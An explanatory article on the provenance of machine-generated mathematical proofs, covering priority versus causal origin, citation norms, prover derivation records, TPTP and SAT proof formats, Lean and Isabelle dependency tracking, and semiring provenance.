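# Provenance in Machine-Generated Proofs

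## What it means to say where a proof came from

The provenance of a mathematical proof is the origin of its steps. This includes the facts each step relies on, the texts and people that suggested it, and who published it first. For proofs written by people, provenance has mostly interested historians and, occasionally, people disputing credit. It has become more pressing since computer programs began to prove research-level statements. A program can output a correct argument that closely matches earlier work without citing it, and the program's users and developers may be unable to explain the match.

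A proof is an argument that starts from definitions, axioms and established results and reaches a new statement by steps that a competent reader can check. A lemma is a smaller statement that the author proves on the way to the main one, and most of the difficulty is often in proving a single lemma. According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a set of recommendations based on the shared values of mathematical research, proofs give the highest degree of certainty to their conclusions and also convey understanding. A reader can check an argument without knowing its history. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Noether's theorem, whose validity does not depend on Emmy Noether's standing.

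### One lemma, three questions

In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks a program to settle an open question about networks, and the program outputs a four-page proof. Specialists check it and find no error. The proof depends on a lemma that any network of a certain kind splits into two parts with few links between them. Months later, a reader finds the same lemma, with much the same argument, in a 1968 paper that neither the researcher nor anyone who built the program has read.

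The lemma's logical dependencies are the premises used in its proof, which are the definition of the networks and, say, two textbook theorems. The 1968 paper need not be among them, because the argument is complete without it.

The causal origin of the lemma is the texts, data or people that led the program to it. Developers may have trained the program on the 1968 paper, or on a later textbook that repeated the trick without naming its inventor. The researcher's wording may have hinted at the trick, or the program may have assembled the lemma from general techniques. Any of these histories could have produced the same four pages.

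Priority for the lemma goes to whoever published it first. Unless someone finds an earlier source, that is the 1968 author, whether or not the program drew on the paper.

Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar case, in which a researcher drafts a manuscript with ChatGPT and the text reproduces insights from an obscure 1975 paper without citing it. They call this the "provenance problem".

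### Provers, proof assistants and language models

How much anyone can learn about a proof's causal origin depends on the kind of program that produced it. An automated theorem prover searches for a proof by fixed logical rules, without a person guiding each step. Its user supplies axioms, known lemmas and the statement to prove, and the program keeps combining them until it reaches a proof or runs out of time. Avigad's *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* describes an early example from 1954, when Martin Davis programmed a procedure for deciding statements of simple arithmetic and used it to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. A classical prover has little to work with except its input and its rules, so a record of the statements it combined also shows most of what led it to each step. Logical dependency and causal origin are therefore nearly the same for such a proof, although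 its origin also includes a person's choice of input.

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean or Isabelle, in which people or other programs write proofs in a formal language. A small trusted core, the kernel, checks every step but has no part in finding the argument. Assistants can call on automated provers for help. Isabelle's tool Sledgehammer, for example, picks a couple of hundred theorems from the library that might be useful, sends the problem to outside provers, and rebuilds a proof from what they return. In one rebuilding method that Avigad describes, the assistant keeps only the list of theorems the outside prover needed and searches again with its own tools, so the proof the kernel accepts may differ from the one the outside prover found.

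A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it writes by repeating that prediction a fragment at a time. Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the answer may be a proof in ordinary mathematical prose or in code that Lean can check. Training uses the texts to adjust the model's numerical parameters. As Mossel (2026) points out in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the model keeps no record linking a passage of its output to the documents that supported it. A proof from a language model can therefore state all its logical dependencies and still contain no information about its causal origin.

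### What academic citation tracks

In *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance*, a post on his blog 4gravitons, the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel argues that publishing norms make essentially no effort to track provenance. By provenance he means causal origin, or whose work actually shaped an idea. If he is right, a bibliography of the usual kind is not enough to show where a machine's proof came from.

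Von Hippel's evidence is how colleagues behave when a reference is missing. An author who fails to cite the first publication of an idea gets emails asking for the citation, and reviewers may request it. An author who leaves out a secondary source that merely helped is much less likely to hear from anybody, unless the paper borrows something original to that source, such as notation. Authors do credit direct influence in the acknowledgements, by thanking colleagues for "helpful discussions", but he observes that no one lists those thanks on a CV or weighs them in hiring or promotion.

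Von Hippel's example is Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind the modern account of the nuclear forces. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published it in 1954. Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea earlier and to have done most of the key calculations, but he held them back because the theory did not appear to describe the real world. Von Hippel adds that there is evidence Yang had read a letter from Pauli on the topic, in which case the theory's causal origin would trace back to Pauli.

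The surviving documents are better evidence that Pauli did the earlier work than that Yang drew on it. Straumann's *On Pauli's invention of non-abelian Kaluza-Klein Theory in 1953* describes a manuscript containing the essentials of the theory, which Pauli sent to Abraham Pais in July 1953, and two seminars that Pauli gave on it in Zürich that November. But Pauli wrote to Yang shortly after Yang had presented his joint work with Mills at Princeton in late February 1954, so that letter cannot have been the source. In recollections that O'Raifeartaigh and Straumann reprint in *Early History of Gauge Theories and Kaluza-Klein Theories*, Yang says that he learned field theory from Pauli's articles as a graduate student and made several failed attempts to extend its treatment of electromagnetism before he began to work with Mills. Pauli's articles are therefore part of the causal origin of Yang–Mills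 theory, but nothing in these documents ties the theory to the 1953 manuscript. Yang was an interested party, however, and word of the Zürich seminars could have reached him by another route.

Even priority is less clear here than the name suggests. Pauli derived his equations from a version of general relativity with extra dimensions. *Symmetries and the Weak Interactions* (2011) credits Yang and Mills with first understanding that the theory works on a fixed, flat background, without general relativity. The central formula in Pauli's manuscript, for the strength of the field, had already appeared in a 1938 paper by Oskar Klein, as O'Raifeartaigh and Straumann note. Who came first depends on whether "the idea" means that formula or the theory without general relativity. The invented lemma would raise the same difficulty if the 1968 paper proved only a special case of it, or used the method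 for another purpose.

Because priority differs from causal origin, an author can owe a citation even when nobody copied anything. The researcher in the invented case should cite the 1968 paper on learning of it, even if the program had never processed any of it. A source can also shape a proof without being the first. Suppose the program got the lemma from lecture notes written in 1995. By the custom that von Hippel describes, the researcher would have to cite the 1968 paper, even though it played no direct part in the proof, and could leave out the notes.

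Professional codes give causal origin somewhat more weight. The European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025) gives authors two separate duties. They should carefully try to determine whether their results are new, which is a matter of priority. They should also not publish as their own any results they learned from others, whether in print, in a lecture or in conversation, which is a matter of causal origin. The American Mathematical Society's *Ethical Guidelines* (2005) call for credit even to unpublished material. They justify attribution on the grounds that careers depend on it and that it informs the community when, where "and sometimes how" original ideas entered mathematics. These codes do not refute von Hippel's account of practice, because they forbid authors to pass off borrowed results but do not require a general record of what influenced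 the work.

Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, stress that citations also situate a claim within existing research and enable scrutiny of it. OpenAI uses "attribution" in a different sense. In a statement that the newsletter Silicon Reckoner quotes in *Quick clarification on authorship*, the company says that attribution should honestly reflect how a result came about, and explains that its system, not its staff, generated the mathematical arguments. Such a statement identifies the machine that wrote the proof but not the texts that the machine's steps drew on.

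### Reuse and rediscovery

Unattributed reuse means using someone's idea, argument or text without naming the source, whatever the intent. Whether it counts as plagiarism when a machine does it is disputed. Independent rediscovery means reaching a known result without drawing on the earlier work. The two differ in whether the earlier work contributed to the later proof, but a reader may not be able to tell them apart by comparing the texts, since in both cases the later proof can match the earlier one without citing it.

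The text of a proof sometimes shows where it came from. A misprint, an odd choice of notation or a long run of wording shared with an earlier text is hard to explain as coincidence. Such clues tend to be rare in mathematics, because a short lemma may have only one natural proof and a language model can restate a borrowed argument in different words and symbols.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, on 700 Paul Erdős problems that an online database listed as open. For four of them, Aletheia produced a correct solution and human auditors later found another in the literature. The team checked the logs of the agent's reasoning, found no sign that it had taken its solutions directly from the published ones, and classed all four as independent rediscoveries.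 They concede that the agent may have absorbed the published solutions during training or through intermediate sources. "Independent" here means that the logs showed no direct copying, which is weaker than strict independence. One of the four problems had been answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, which has priority even though the remark was apparently made without knowing that it resolved a question of Erdős's.

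Access to the training data would help show where a proof came from. Mossel writes that the same lemma is evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism depending on whether one can point to a near-duplicate in that data, which the major commercial developers do not release. But a near-duplicate would show only that the model could have reused the lemma, much as a mathematician may own a book and still arrive at one of its results unaided. Failure to find a near-duplicate would not be conclusive either because, as Mossel notes, the data may contain the idea in another formulation or language.

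A finer comparison of the two proofs does not solve this problem. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) develops ways to measure how much proofs differ, and it treats whether two arguments are the same as a separate question from whether one could have informed the other through a model's data. Machine proofs also resemble each other for reasons that may have nothing to do with a particular source. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and machine proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Citation similarity was nearly twice as high among AI runs as between AI and human proofs, and the pattern held across different models.

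Shared tools also make it harder to call two proofs independent. *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, in *Scientific American*, describes a case from quantum cryptography. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai separately gave the same open question to the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart. Neither side had seen the other's proof, but both credited the core ideas to the model, so their agreement is weaker evidence of separate discovery than agreement between two people who had read different things. Just before posting, Ananth also remembered having seen the model's first proposed construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same scheme earlier that year, and the new work added a proof that the scheme offered stronger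 security. Ananth's recollection supplied the missing reference, but he could not tell from it whether the model had drawn on Broadbent's paper.

### Records and later accounts

The best evidence of causal origin is a record made during the search for the proof, such as a prover's log of the statements it combined, the dated prompts and replies of a session with a language model, or a mathematician's notebook. Someone who assembles an account afterwards has to work backwards from the finished proof to plausible sources, and may list works that agree with every step but played no part in finding it.

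Most published mathematics is an account written after the fact. In another post, 4gravitons' *Hypothesis* (2026), von Hippel writes that authors polish a result into pure argument before it reaches print, and that most mathematics papers do not even mention the motivation for the work, let alone the path to the result. Records made at the time also have gaps. Aletheia's logs cover the run but not the training that preceded it. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit asks OpenAI to document the training data behind one of its results, along with the agents, prompts and dates, which would partly fill this kind of gap.

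The evidence for the history of Yang–Mills theory includes both records made at the time and later recollections. Pauli headed his manuscript "Written down July 22-25 1953", so historians can date his work to within a few days. To establish what Yang knew in the months before his seminar, they rely largely on what he wrote years later.

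## How automated provers record the steps and lemmas they use

An automated theorem prover can log each step as it takes it in a derivation record, a graph whose starting points are the statements the user supplied. Every later statement points back to the earlier ones from which the prover derived it. SAT solvers and proof assistants keep other kinds of records, some of which leave gaps that a second program has to fill in.

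### From the negated goal to a contradiction

Vampire and E are widely used provers for first-order logic, the logic of statements about all or some objects. Both work by contradiction. The user supplies facts and a goal, and the prover adds the negation of the goal to the facts. If the enlarged set leads to a contradiction, the goal follows from the original facts.

Before the search starts, the prover rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". The fact "if x is divisible by 4, then x is even" becomes the clause "x is not divisible by 4, or x is even". The basic rule for combining clauses is resolution. It takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, removes that pair, and joins whatever remains into a new clause. If the match requires it, the rule first substitutes a particular object for a variable. When nothing remains,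 the result is the empty clause, which is a contradiction because it has no alternative that could make it true.

Current provers add rules for equations and many other refinements, but their search follows the same basic pattern. In *Proof Generation for Saturating First-Order Theorem Provers*, Schulz and Sutcliffe describe the loop that the main provers share. The prover keeps processed and unprocessed clauses in separate sets and moves clauses to the processed set one at a time. After each move, it adds every new clause that a single inference can produce from the moved clause and the processed ones. It uses heuristics to choose which clause to move next, and this choice strongly affects what it can prove.

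The prover stores each new clause with the rule that produced it and the clauses it came from, called its parents. When the prover derives the empty clause, it traces the parents back to the input, and the clauses along the way make up the proof. Most inferences in a search contribute nothing to the proof, and as Schulz and Sutcliffe point out, the prover can identify the useful ones only after the search is over.

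### A worked example

Suppose a prover must show that a² is even, given that a is divisible by 4, that every number divisible by 4 is even, and that the square of every even number is even. The user also supplies a true but irrelevant lemma, that no number divisible by 4 is prime. To keep the run short, this prover applies an "if ... then" fact only after establishing the "if" part. Real provers use similar restrictions to limit the number of inferences.

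| No. | Clause | Rule | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is not divisible by 4, or x is even | input | |
| 2 | x is not even, or x² is even | input | |
| 3 | a is divisible by 4 | input | |
| 4 | x is not divisible by 4, or x is not prime | input | |
| 5 | a² is not even | negated goal | |
| 6 | a is even | resolution | 1, 3 |
| 7 | a is not prime | resolution | 3, 4 |
| 8 | a² is even | resolution | 2, 6 |
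| 9 | (a²)² is even | resolution | 2, 8 |
| 10 | contradiction | resolution | 5, 8 |

To derive clause 6 with the rule, the prover puts a in place of x in clause 1, which gives "a is not divisible by 4, or a is even". Clause 3 contradicts the first alternative, so only "a is even" remains.

Reading backwards from clause 10 leads to clauses 5 and 8, from there to 2 and 6, and from 6 to 1 and 3:

```
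In the proof:

   1 ──┐
       ├──> 6 ──┐
   3 ──┘        ├──> 8 ──┐
            2 ──┘        ├──> 10  contradiction
                     5 ──┘

Left out:

   3, 4 ──> 7            2, 8 ──> 9
```

The prover used the lemma about primes to derive clause 7 during the search, but no path leads from clause 10 back to either one, so neither is part of the proof. Clause 9 is also excluded, because the prover derived it by applying a useful lemma one more time than necessary. The proof depends on facts 1, 2 and 3.

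A prover with different heuristics could have worked from the goal instead. Clauses 5 and 2 give "a is not even". Combining this with clause 1 gives "a is not divisible by 4", which contradicts clause 3. The resulting graph has the same starting points but different clauses in between. Both runs would produce the same list of facts used but different full records.

Real records look much like the table. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) prints one for the claim that summing two lists of real numbers separately gives the same total as joining the lists and summing the result. Vampire's proof has 19 numbered clauses. Clause 13, for instance, is listed with the name of a rule, "subsumption resolution", and the numbers of its parents, 10 and 1. The paper also notes that Vampire removes parts of the input before the search if it can detect that they will not help. It could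 well discard the lemma about primes at that stage, since no other clause mentions primes.

Schulz and Sutcliffe give a small example from E in which the proof also leaves out unused facts. The six axioms include statements that John is human, that John got an F, that some human got an A, and that an A is not an F. The goal is to prove that some human is not John. Of these four axioms, E's proof uses only the last three. John does not have to be human, because the different grades are enough to show that he is not the person who got an A.

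### The TPTP notation

Most major provers can write their proofs in a common language from TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a library of test problems. People often call the proof format TSTP, after a companion library of provers' outputs named Thousands of Solutions from Theorem Provers. TPTP's *Annotated Formulae* specifies that each entry has a name, a role such as axiom or conjecture, the formula, and a source that records where the formula came from.

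In this notation the proof from the worked example could look as follows. The sign `~` means "not", `|` means "or", and `![X]` means "for all X".

```
fof(div4_even, axiom, ![X]: (div4(X) => even(X)),
    file('square.p', div4_even)).
fof(even_square, axiom, ![X]: (even(X) => even(square(X))),
    file('square.p', even_square)).
fof(a_div4, axiom, div4(a),
    file('square.p', a_div4)).
fof(goal, conjecture, even(square(a)),
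    file('square.p', goal)).
```

cnf(c1, plain, (~div4(X) | even(X)),
    inference(clausify, [status(thm)], [div4_even])).
cnf(c2, plain, (~even(X) | even(square(X))),
    inference(clausify, [status(thm)], [even_square])).
cnf(c3, plain, div4(a),
    inference(clausify, [status(thm)], [a_div4])).
cnf(c5, negated_conjecture, ~even(square(a)),
    inference(negate, [status(cth)], [goal])).
cnf(c6, plain, even(a),
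    inference(resolution, [status(thm)], [c1, c3])).
cnf(c8, plain, even(square(a)),
    inference(resolution, [status(thm)], [c2, c6])).
cnf(c10, plain, $false,
    inference(resolution, [status(thm)], [c5, c8])).
```

Each formula that the prover reads from the input has a `file` record with the file's name and the formula's name in that file. Each formula that it derives has an `inference` record with the rule, a status and a list of parents (the formulas it was derived from). *TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics* (2025) describes the status as the semantic relationship between a formula and its parents. The status `thm` means that the formula follows from its parents. The status `cth` means that the formula's negation follows from them, as is the case for the negated goal. The status `esa` marks steps that preserve only whether the whole set of formulas can be true together,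 such as replacing "some human got an A" with a statement that uses a new name for that human.

TPTP's rules for acceptable derivations require a proof to show only the relevant steps. Every parent that an entry names must exist in the derivation, and the graph must have no cycles. A step must "aim to list exactly those parents that are used", but it may list one that it didn't need. In TPTP's example, a prover derives p(a) from p(a) and the equation a = a by making a pointless substitution.

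Nobody has standardised the names of the inference rules, and Schulz and Sutcliffe acknowledge that the format does not always give enough detail to repeat a proof step by step. The checking program GDV instead uses a trusted prover to check, separately for each step, whether the formula has the stated relation to its parents. A successful check confirms the logical dependency without repeating the original prover's inference.

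The recorded provenance ends at the `file` record, which points to the formula `even_square` in the file `square.p`. The record contains no information about who discovered the lemma or who deserves credit for it.

### The cost of keeping the record

Provers constantly simplify their clauses during the search, which complicates recording each clause's parents. They replace a clause with a shorter version or delete it as redundant, and an earlier step may then point to a clause that no longer exists. Schulz and Sutcliffe compare several remedies. Older versions of E wrote every intermediate step to a file and extracted the proof at the end, which added 100 to 200 percent to the running time and became unmanageable for searches of more than a few minutes. SPASS keeps all versions of every clause in memory, at an overhead of about 100 percent. Newer versions of E archive only the clauses that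 have taken part in an inference or helped to simplify another clause. There are few of these, and the overhead is barely measurable.

More detailed records take longer to produce. *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Vampire recorded enough detail for Dedukti, an independent proof checker, to verify every step. Vampire proved 7,839 test problems without this recording and five fewer with it. Producing the detailed proofs added 24.5 percent to the search time on average, but the overhead reached a factor of ten on some problems and nearly a hundred on a few.

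A complete record can still contain a wrong step. According to *When Agda met Vampire* (2026), Vampire has no kernel or similar safety mechanism, and users should treat its recorded steps as untrusted. It has around 200 inference rules, so errors could occur in many places. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026) extends Vampire to write out its steps as theorems, each of which the proof assistant Lean then checks. This keeps Vampire's own derivation, which other ways of checking a proof often discard.

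### SAT solvers and their proof logs

A SAT solver receives clauses built from variables that can be true or false and looks for values that make all the clauses true at once. If it finds such values, anyone can check them by substitution. If none exist, the solver supports that result with a log of the clauses it learned during the search, ending with the empty clause.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. No choice of x and y satisfies all four of its clauses. The two main log formats, DRAT and LRAT, record the refutation differently:

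```
Formula               DRAT log           LRAT log

1.  x or y            x                  5.  x               from 1, 2
2.  x or not y        (empty clause)     6.  (empty clause)  from 5, 3, 4
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
```

To check the learned clause x, a program assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, which makes clause 2 false, so x cannot be false. To check the empty clause, the program uses clause 5, which makes x true. Clause 3 then makes y true, which makes clause 4 false.

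An LRAT log lists the clauses that each check needs, in order of use. A DRAT log has only the learned clauses, so the checker must search the whole formula for the clauses it needs. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2021) estimates that checking a DRAT proof typically takes about twice as long as solving the original problem, while the time to check an LRAT proof is negligible by comparison.

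The designers of DRAT left the parents out deliberately. In *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (2016), Heule puts ease of writing the proofs first among the design goals, so that many solvers would support the format. Baek and colleagues explain that this omission loses information the solver has in memory when it learns a clause, namely how it derived that clause. But for some kinds of step, turning that information into a list of parents is complicated and takes a lot of computation. The work is also wasted if the formula turns out to be satisfiable, because then nobody needs the proof.

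The parents are usually restored afterwards. In *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016), which introduced LRAT, a fast but unverified program checks the DRAT log and writes an LRAT version, which a small, formally verified checker then confirms. The LRAT version therefore lists the parents that the unverified program found, which may differ from the solver's. Suppose the formula above also contained the clauses "x or z" and "x or not z". These imply x just as clauses 1 and 2 do, and the solver may have learned x from them. The DRAT log would look the same either way, and an unverified program that tried clauses 1 and 2 first would list those as the parents.

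Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that the intermediate program might even produce a valid proof from an incorrect one. The conclusion still holds, since the verified checker checks only the final version, but a correct LRAT proof is therefore weak evidence of how the solver reasoned. The unverified programs in the chain do have errors. Philipp, whose project had AI agents build verified checkers, reports defects that affect correctness in three existing proof checkers, including drat-trim, the standard DRAT checker.

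Baek and colleagues propose FRAT as a compromise. The solver records a step's parents where doing so takes little computation, and the conversion program reuses them and finds the rest. In their benchmarks, the median time to produce an LRAT proof was more than 84 percent lower than with DRAT. FRAT also helps with provenance because some of the recorded parents come from the solver itself.

Both formats also allow a solver to add a clause that does not follow from earlier clauses, as long as adding it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. To check this, a program has to compare the new clause with every clause that contains the opposite of one of its terms. An LRAT log lists all of those clauses too, including ones the checker only had to test, so the clauses listed for such a step are not all "parents" in the sense used for resolution proofs.

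Solvers also log many clauses that turn out to be useless, because they have to record each clause before they can tell whether it will matter. A checker can remove these by reading the log backward, as in the worked example. It starts at the empty clause, marks the clauses used to derive it, and does the same for each marked clause it reaches, skipping the rest. The marked clauses from the original formula form an unsatisfiable core, a part of the formula that is already contradictory. In Philipp's example the core is the entire formula. If the two clauses with z are present, there are two possible cores, and the checker reports one or the other depending on which parents it found for x. The assumptions in a core found this way are enough for the contradiction, but they may not be the smallest such set.

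### Kernels and proof terms

Lean records a proof as a single expression, the proof term. People and programs usually write Lean proofs with tactics, which are short commands that tell the system how to proceed, and Lean compiles these commands into the term. The kernel then checks the term. For the worked example, the term could be

```
even_square a (div4_even a a_div4)
```

Here, applying `div4_even` to a and the fact `a_div4` gives a proof that a is even, and `even_square` turns this into a proof that a² is even. The expression names every lemma it uses. The lemma about primes may be in the same file, but it does not appear in the expression, so the theorem does not depend on it.

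Lean's built-in command `#print axioms` follows the references in a proof term through all the theorems they lead to and prints only the axioms it reaches, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. It does not list the lemmas used along the way, so if `even_square` is a proved theorem, the command omits it. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) state in *The Network Structure of Mathlib* that Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, rests on exactly three axioms. They concern the equality of equivalent propositions, the axiom of choice, and the construction of quotients. The printed list is therefore much the same for a deep theorem of number theory as for an exercise. The command is useful for catching unfinished proofs, because Lean marks a gap with a special axiom that appears in the list.

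To list the lemmas a proof uses, a program has to collect their names from the proof term. The list covers only the finished term, so if a tactic tried a dozen lemmas and kept one, the other eleven don't appear.

In Isabelle, only a fixed set of kernel operations can create theorems. By default, Isabelle does not keep the full proof term, but it attaches to each theorem the names of the theorems that contributed to it. The `thm_deps` command prints the names of those that a proof used directly. For the worked example, it would print a list of names without showing how the proof combined them.

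### What Sledgehammer keeps of an outside proof

When Isabelle's Sledgehammer calls outside provers, the record changes at each handover. If Sledgehammer doesn't initially select a library theorem, that theorem cannot appear in any later record, even if it would have been natural to use.

Records of earlier proofs can improve this selection. In *Dependencies in Formal Mathematics*, Alama, Mamane and Urban (2011) took 2,078 problems from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant, and gave Vampire all the preceding theorems and definitions as possible premises for each. Vampire solved 567 with a limit of ten seconds per problem. When a program trained on the dependencies of earlier proofs picked out the likely premises, Vampire solved 717. The lemmas available to a prover may therefore reflect how people proved other theorems, although the prover's own record does not show this.

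If an outside prover finds a proof, Sledgehammer extracts the names of the input facts used in it. In the worked example, these would be `div4_even`, `even_square` and `a_div4`, and the lemma about primes would already have been dropped.

The list may still be longer than necessary, so Sledgehammer minimises it by removing one lemma at a time and retrying the proof. It restores the lemma if the proof fails or exceeds the time limit. At the end, removing any remaining lemma would stop the proof from succeeding within that limit. A different list might have worked equally well, and a lemma may remain only because the proof without it would have taken too long.

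What the user finally inserts into the Isabelle file is often a single line:

```
by (metis div4_even even_square a_div4)
```

Metis, the small prover inside Isabelle, repeats the search with these three lemmas, so the file contains none of the outside prover's steps. Metis may not need all three. Sledgehammer can also translate the outside proof into a longer Isabelle text that includes the intermediate statements. This keeps more of the original, although Sledgehammer turns the proof by contradiction into a direct one.

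Lean has a counterpart to Metis called Duper, by Joshua Clune, Yicheng Qian and Alexander Bentkamp. Avigad reports that it performs about as well as Metis on standard benchmarks and expects it to help bring a tool like Sledgehammer to Lean.

### Dependencies across whole libraries

With enough computing time, researchers can combine the dependencies of individual theorems into a map of an entire library. Alama and colleagues did this for two libraries, using opposite methods. For Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, they modified the program itself so that whenever it registered a new theorem or carried out a proof step, it collected all the statements that the theorem or step referred to.

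This method can catch references that don't appear in the finished proof. Their example is a tactic that first tries the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem and, if that fails, tries a theorem the user has named, such as the Feit–Thompson theorem. The user's command refers only to Feit–Thompson, the tactic's definition adds a reference to Bolzano–Weierstrass, and the finished proof may use either theorem or something else entirely. The modified Coq could record the references at each of these levels, which would partly show how the proof came about as well as what it depends on.

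Mizar gave no comparable access, so Alama and colleagues split each article of the library into tiny articles with one theorem or definition each, then searched for the smallest set of imported items with which Mizar would still accept the result. In *mizar-items* (2011), Alama describes this as a brute-force method that hides something and checks whether Mizar can still verify the item.

| Library | Items | Direct dependencies | Time to extract |
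|---|---|---|---|
| CoRN, for Coq | 9,462 | 175,407 | about 40 minutes |
| First 100 articles of the Mizar library | 9,553 | 704,513 | about one day |

The Mizar collection has four times as many dependencies as the Coq library for almost the same number of items. Alama and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from this difference because the libraries differ in content and style. The two methods also measure different things. The Coq record shows what the program used in a particular run, including facts that an exhaustive strategy drew in unnecessarily. The Mizar method finds a sufficient set of facts from which nothing can be removed, but Mizar may have relied on a different set when it had the whole environment available.

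Detailed dependencies reduce how much a system must recheck after a change. If a library tracks dependencies only by file, changing one item means rechecking everything in all the files that build on it. With the detailed graph, the median number of items to recheck fell from 1,183 to 12.5 for CoRN and from 2,377.5 to 155.5 for the Mizar articles.

Li and colleagues extracted Mathlib's dependency graph as it stood on 2 February 2026 and found 308,129 declarations (theorems, definitions and similar items) with 8,436,366 dependencies between them. They found that Lean had added 74.2 percent of the references and people had written the rest. When someone writes a + 0 = a, for example, Lean has to determine which addition and which zero the symbols refer to, and each answer adds references that do not appear in the source file.

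Basic machinery dominates a simple count of references. The most cited declaration in Mathlib, with 89,936 references, gives meaning to numerals, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem is not among the top 100. A raw list of a theorem's dependencies is therefore a poor guide to the ideas behind it. Li and colleagues suggest that explicitly written references are closer to the dependencies people intended. They also find that 43.9 percent of all dependencies arise only in proofs, not in theorem statements. These dependencies come nearest to a list of the lemmas used.

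Other counts differ because they include different things. *TheoremGraph* (2026) combines 25 Lean libraries and counts 388,105 declarations and 9,585,510 dependencies within libraries, of which Mathlib supplies 97.4 percent. Its Mathlib figures merge several versions of the library. *Compression is all you need* (2026) starts from 463,719 nodes for Mathlib alone.

All of these graphs are coarser than a resolution prover's derivation record. *Compression is all you need* points out that two proofs have identical entries in its graph if they apply the same lemmas the same number of times, even if they apply them in different ways. In the worked example, the run from the facts and the run from the goal would look the same.

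## What a checked derivation does not say about its origins

A checked proof's derivation record or proof term shows which facts the written steps depend on, but not how the proof was produced. The person or program that produced it may have found the theorem by a different argument, copied and renamed a lemma, or followed a hint that isn't recorded in the file. Even when the proof names a library lemma, readers may not be able to trace the name to whoever first proved it.

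### More than one derivation

Take a whole number n and three facts:

- a: n is divisible by 4.
- b: The square of any number divisible by 4 is even.
- c: Multiplying a number divisible by 4 by any whole number gives an even number.

Suppose a theorem T follows from premises a and b, and also from a and c. A prover that finds the first proof stops there and records a and b. If the user got the idea for T from a paper that proves it using c, the record contains no sign of that paper.

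Database researchers have an exact notation for this situation, because an answer to a query can follow from the stored data in several ways. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, give each stored entry its own symbol and compute a polynomial for each answer. As *First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) explains the two operations, multiplication stands for the joint use of facts and addition for their alternative use. When rules define the query, the polynomial comes from derivation trees, which have the answer at the root and stored entries at the leaves. The symbols at the leaves of each tree are multiplied together, and the polynomial is the sum of these products over all the trees. For T there are two:

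```
   a     b           a     c
    \   /             \   /
      T                 T

     ab        +       ac       =   a(b + c)
```

If T's provenance is ab + ac, each letter stands for a fact and each term for a derivation. Setting b to 0 deletes that fact and leaves ac, so T still has a derivation. Setting a to 0 makes both terms 0, so T has none. Setting every letter to 1 gives 2, the number of derivations. A single recorded proof supplies only one term, ab or ac, and nobody can work out the other from that record alone.

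The symbols can also take other values, such as truth values or the number of copies of an entry. The values must form a commutative semiring, which means they can be added and multiplied by the usual rules of arithmetic, though not necessarily subtracted. Green and colleagues prove that, for queries built from a few basic operations, substituting the values into the finished polynomial gives the same result as calculating with them from the start. The polynomial therefore contains all the information in these simpler annotations.

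A plain list of the facts used contains much less information. In one of their examples, two answers have the polynomials 2s² + rs and 2r² + rs. Both answers draw on the entries r and s, so a list cannot distinguish them. The first answer has three derivations. Two use s twice, and the third uses r and s. If r turns out to be unreliable, the first answer still follows from s, but the second has no derivation left. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) has a case with the same shape as T. The full annotation is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃, and a coarser one, known as lineage, merges the two alternatives into x₁x₂x₃.

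Computing every term is often impossible. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) points out that a fact can have infinitely many derivation trees, because rules can be recursive. *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) gets a finite polynomial by keeping only "tight" trees, in which no fact helps to derive itself. This loses nothing when a longer derivation adds no information to a shorter one that uses no other facts. *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (2017) extends the polynomials to first-order logic, including negated facts, but it deals with checking whether a statement is true in a given finite structure, whereas a prover searches for a proof from axioms.

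Even a complete polynomial would record only logical dependency. It would contain both ab and ac but would not show which argument the author had in mind.

### A renamed copy

An author can borrow an argument without depending on the theorem it came from. In the Lean-style code below, the first lemma is credited to an invented paper, and the second lemma is a copy of the first.

```
/-- The argument is from Rivera (1968). -/
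theorem rivera_square (x k : Nat) (h : x = 2 * k) :
    x * x = 2 * (k * x) := by
  rw [h, Nat.mul_assoc]

theorem aux_17 (n j : Nat) (e : n = 2 * j) :
    n * n = 2 * (j * n) := by
  rw [e, Nat.mul_assoc]
```

Both lemmas express the square of an even number as twice another number. The proof replaces x with 2k and then regroups the product. The copy has a new name and new variables, and the comment is gone.

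The Lean kernel treats two proofs the same if they differ only in the names of bound variables and in a comment. Lean identifies bound variables by position, so the proof terms are the same apart from labels that the kernel ignores, and the comment never reaches the kernel. The command that prints a theorem's axioms gives the same result for both. The technology firm noze notes in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that it makes no difference to the kernel whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote the text.

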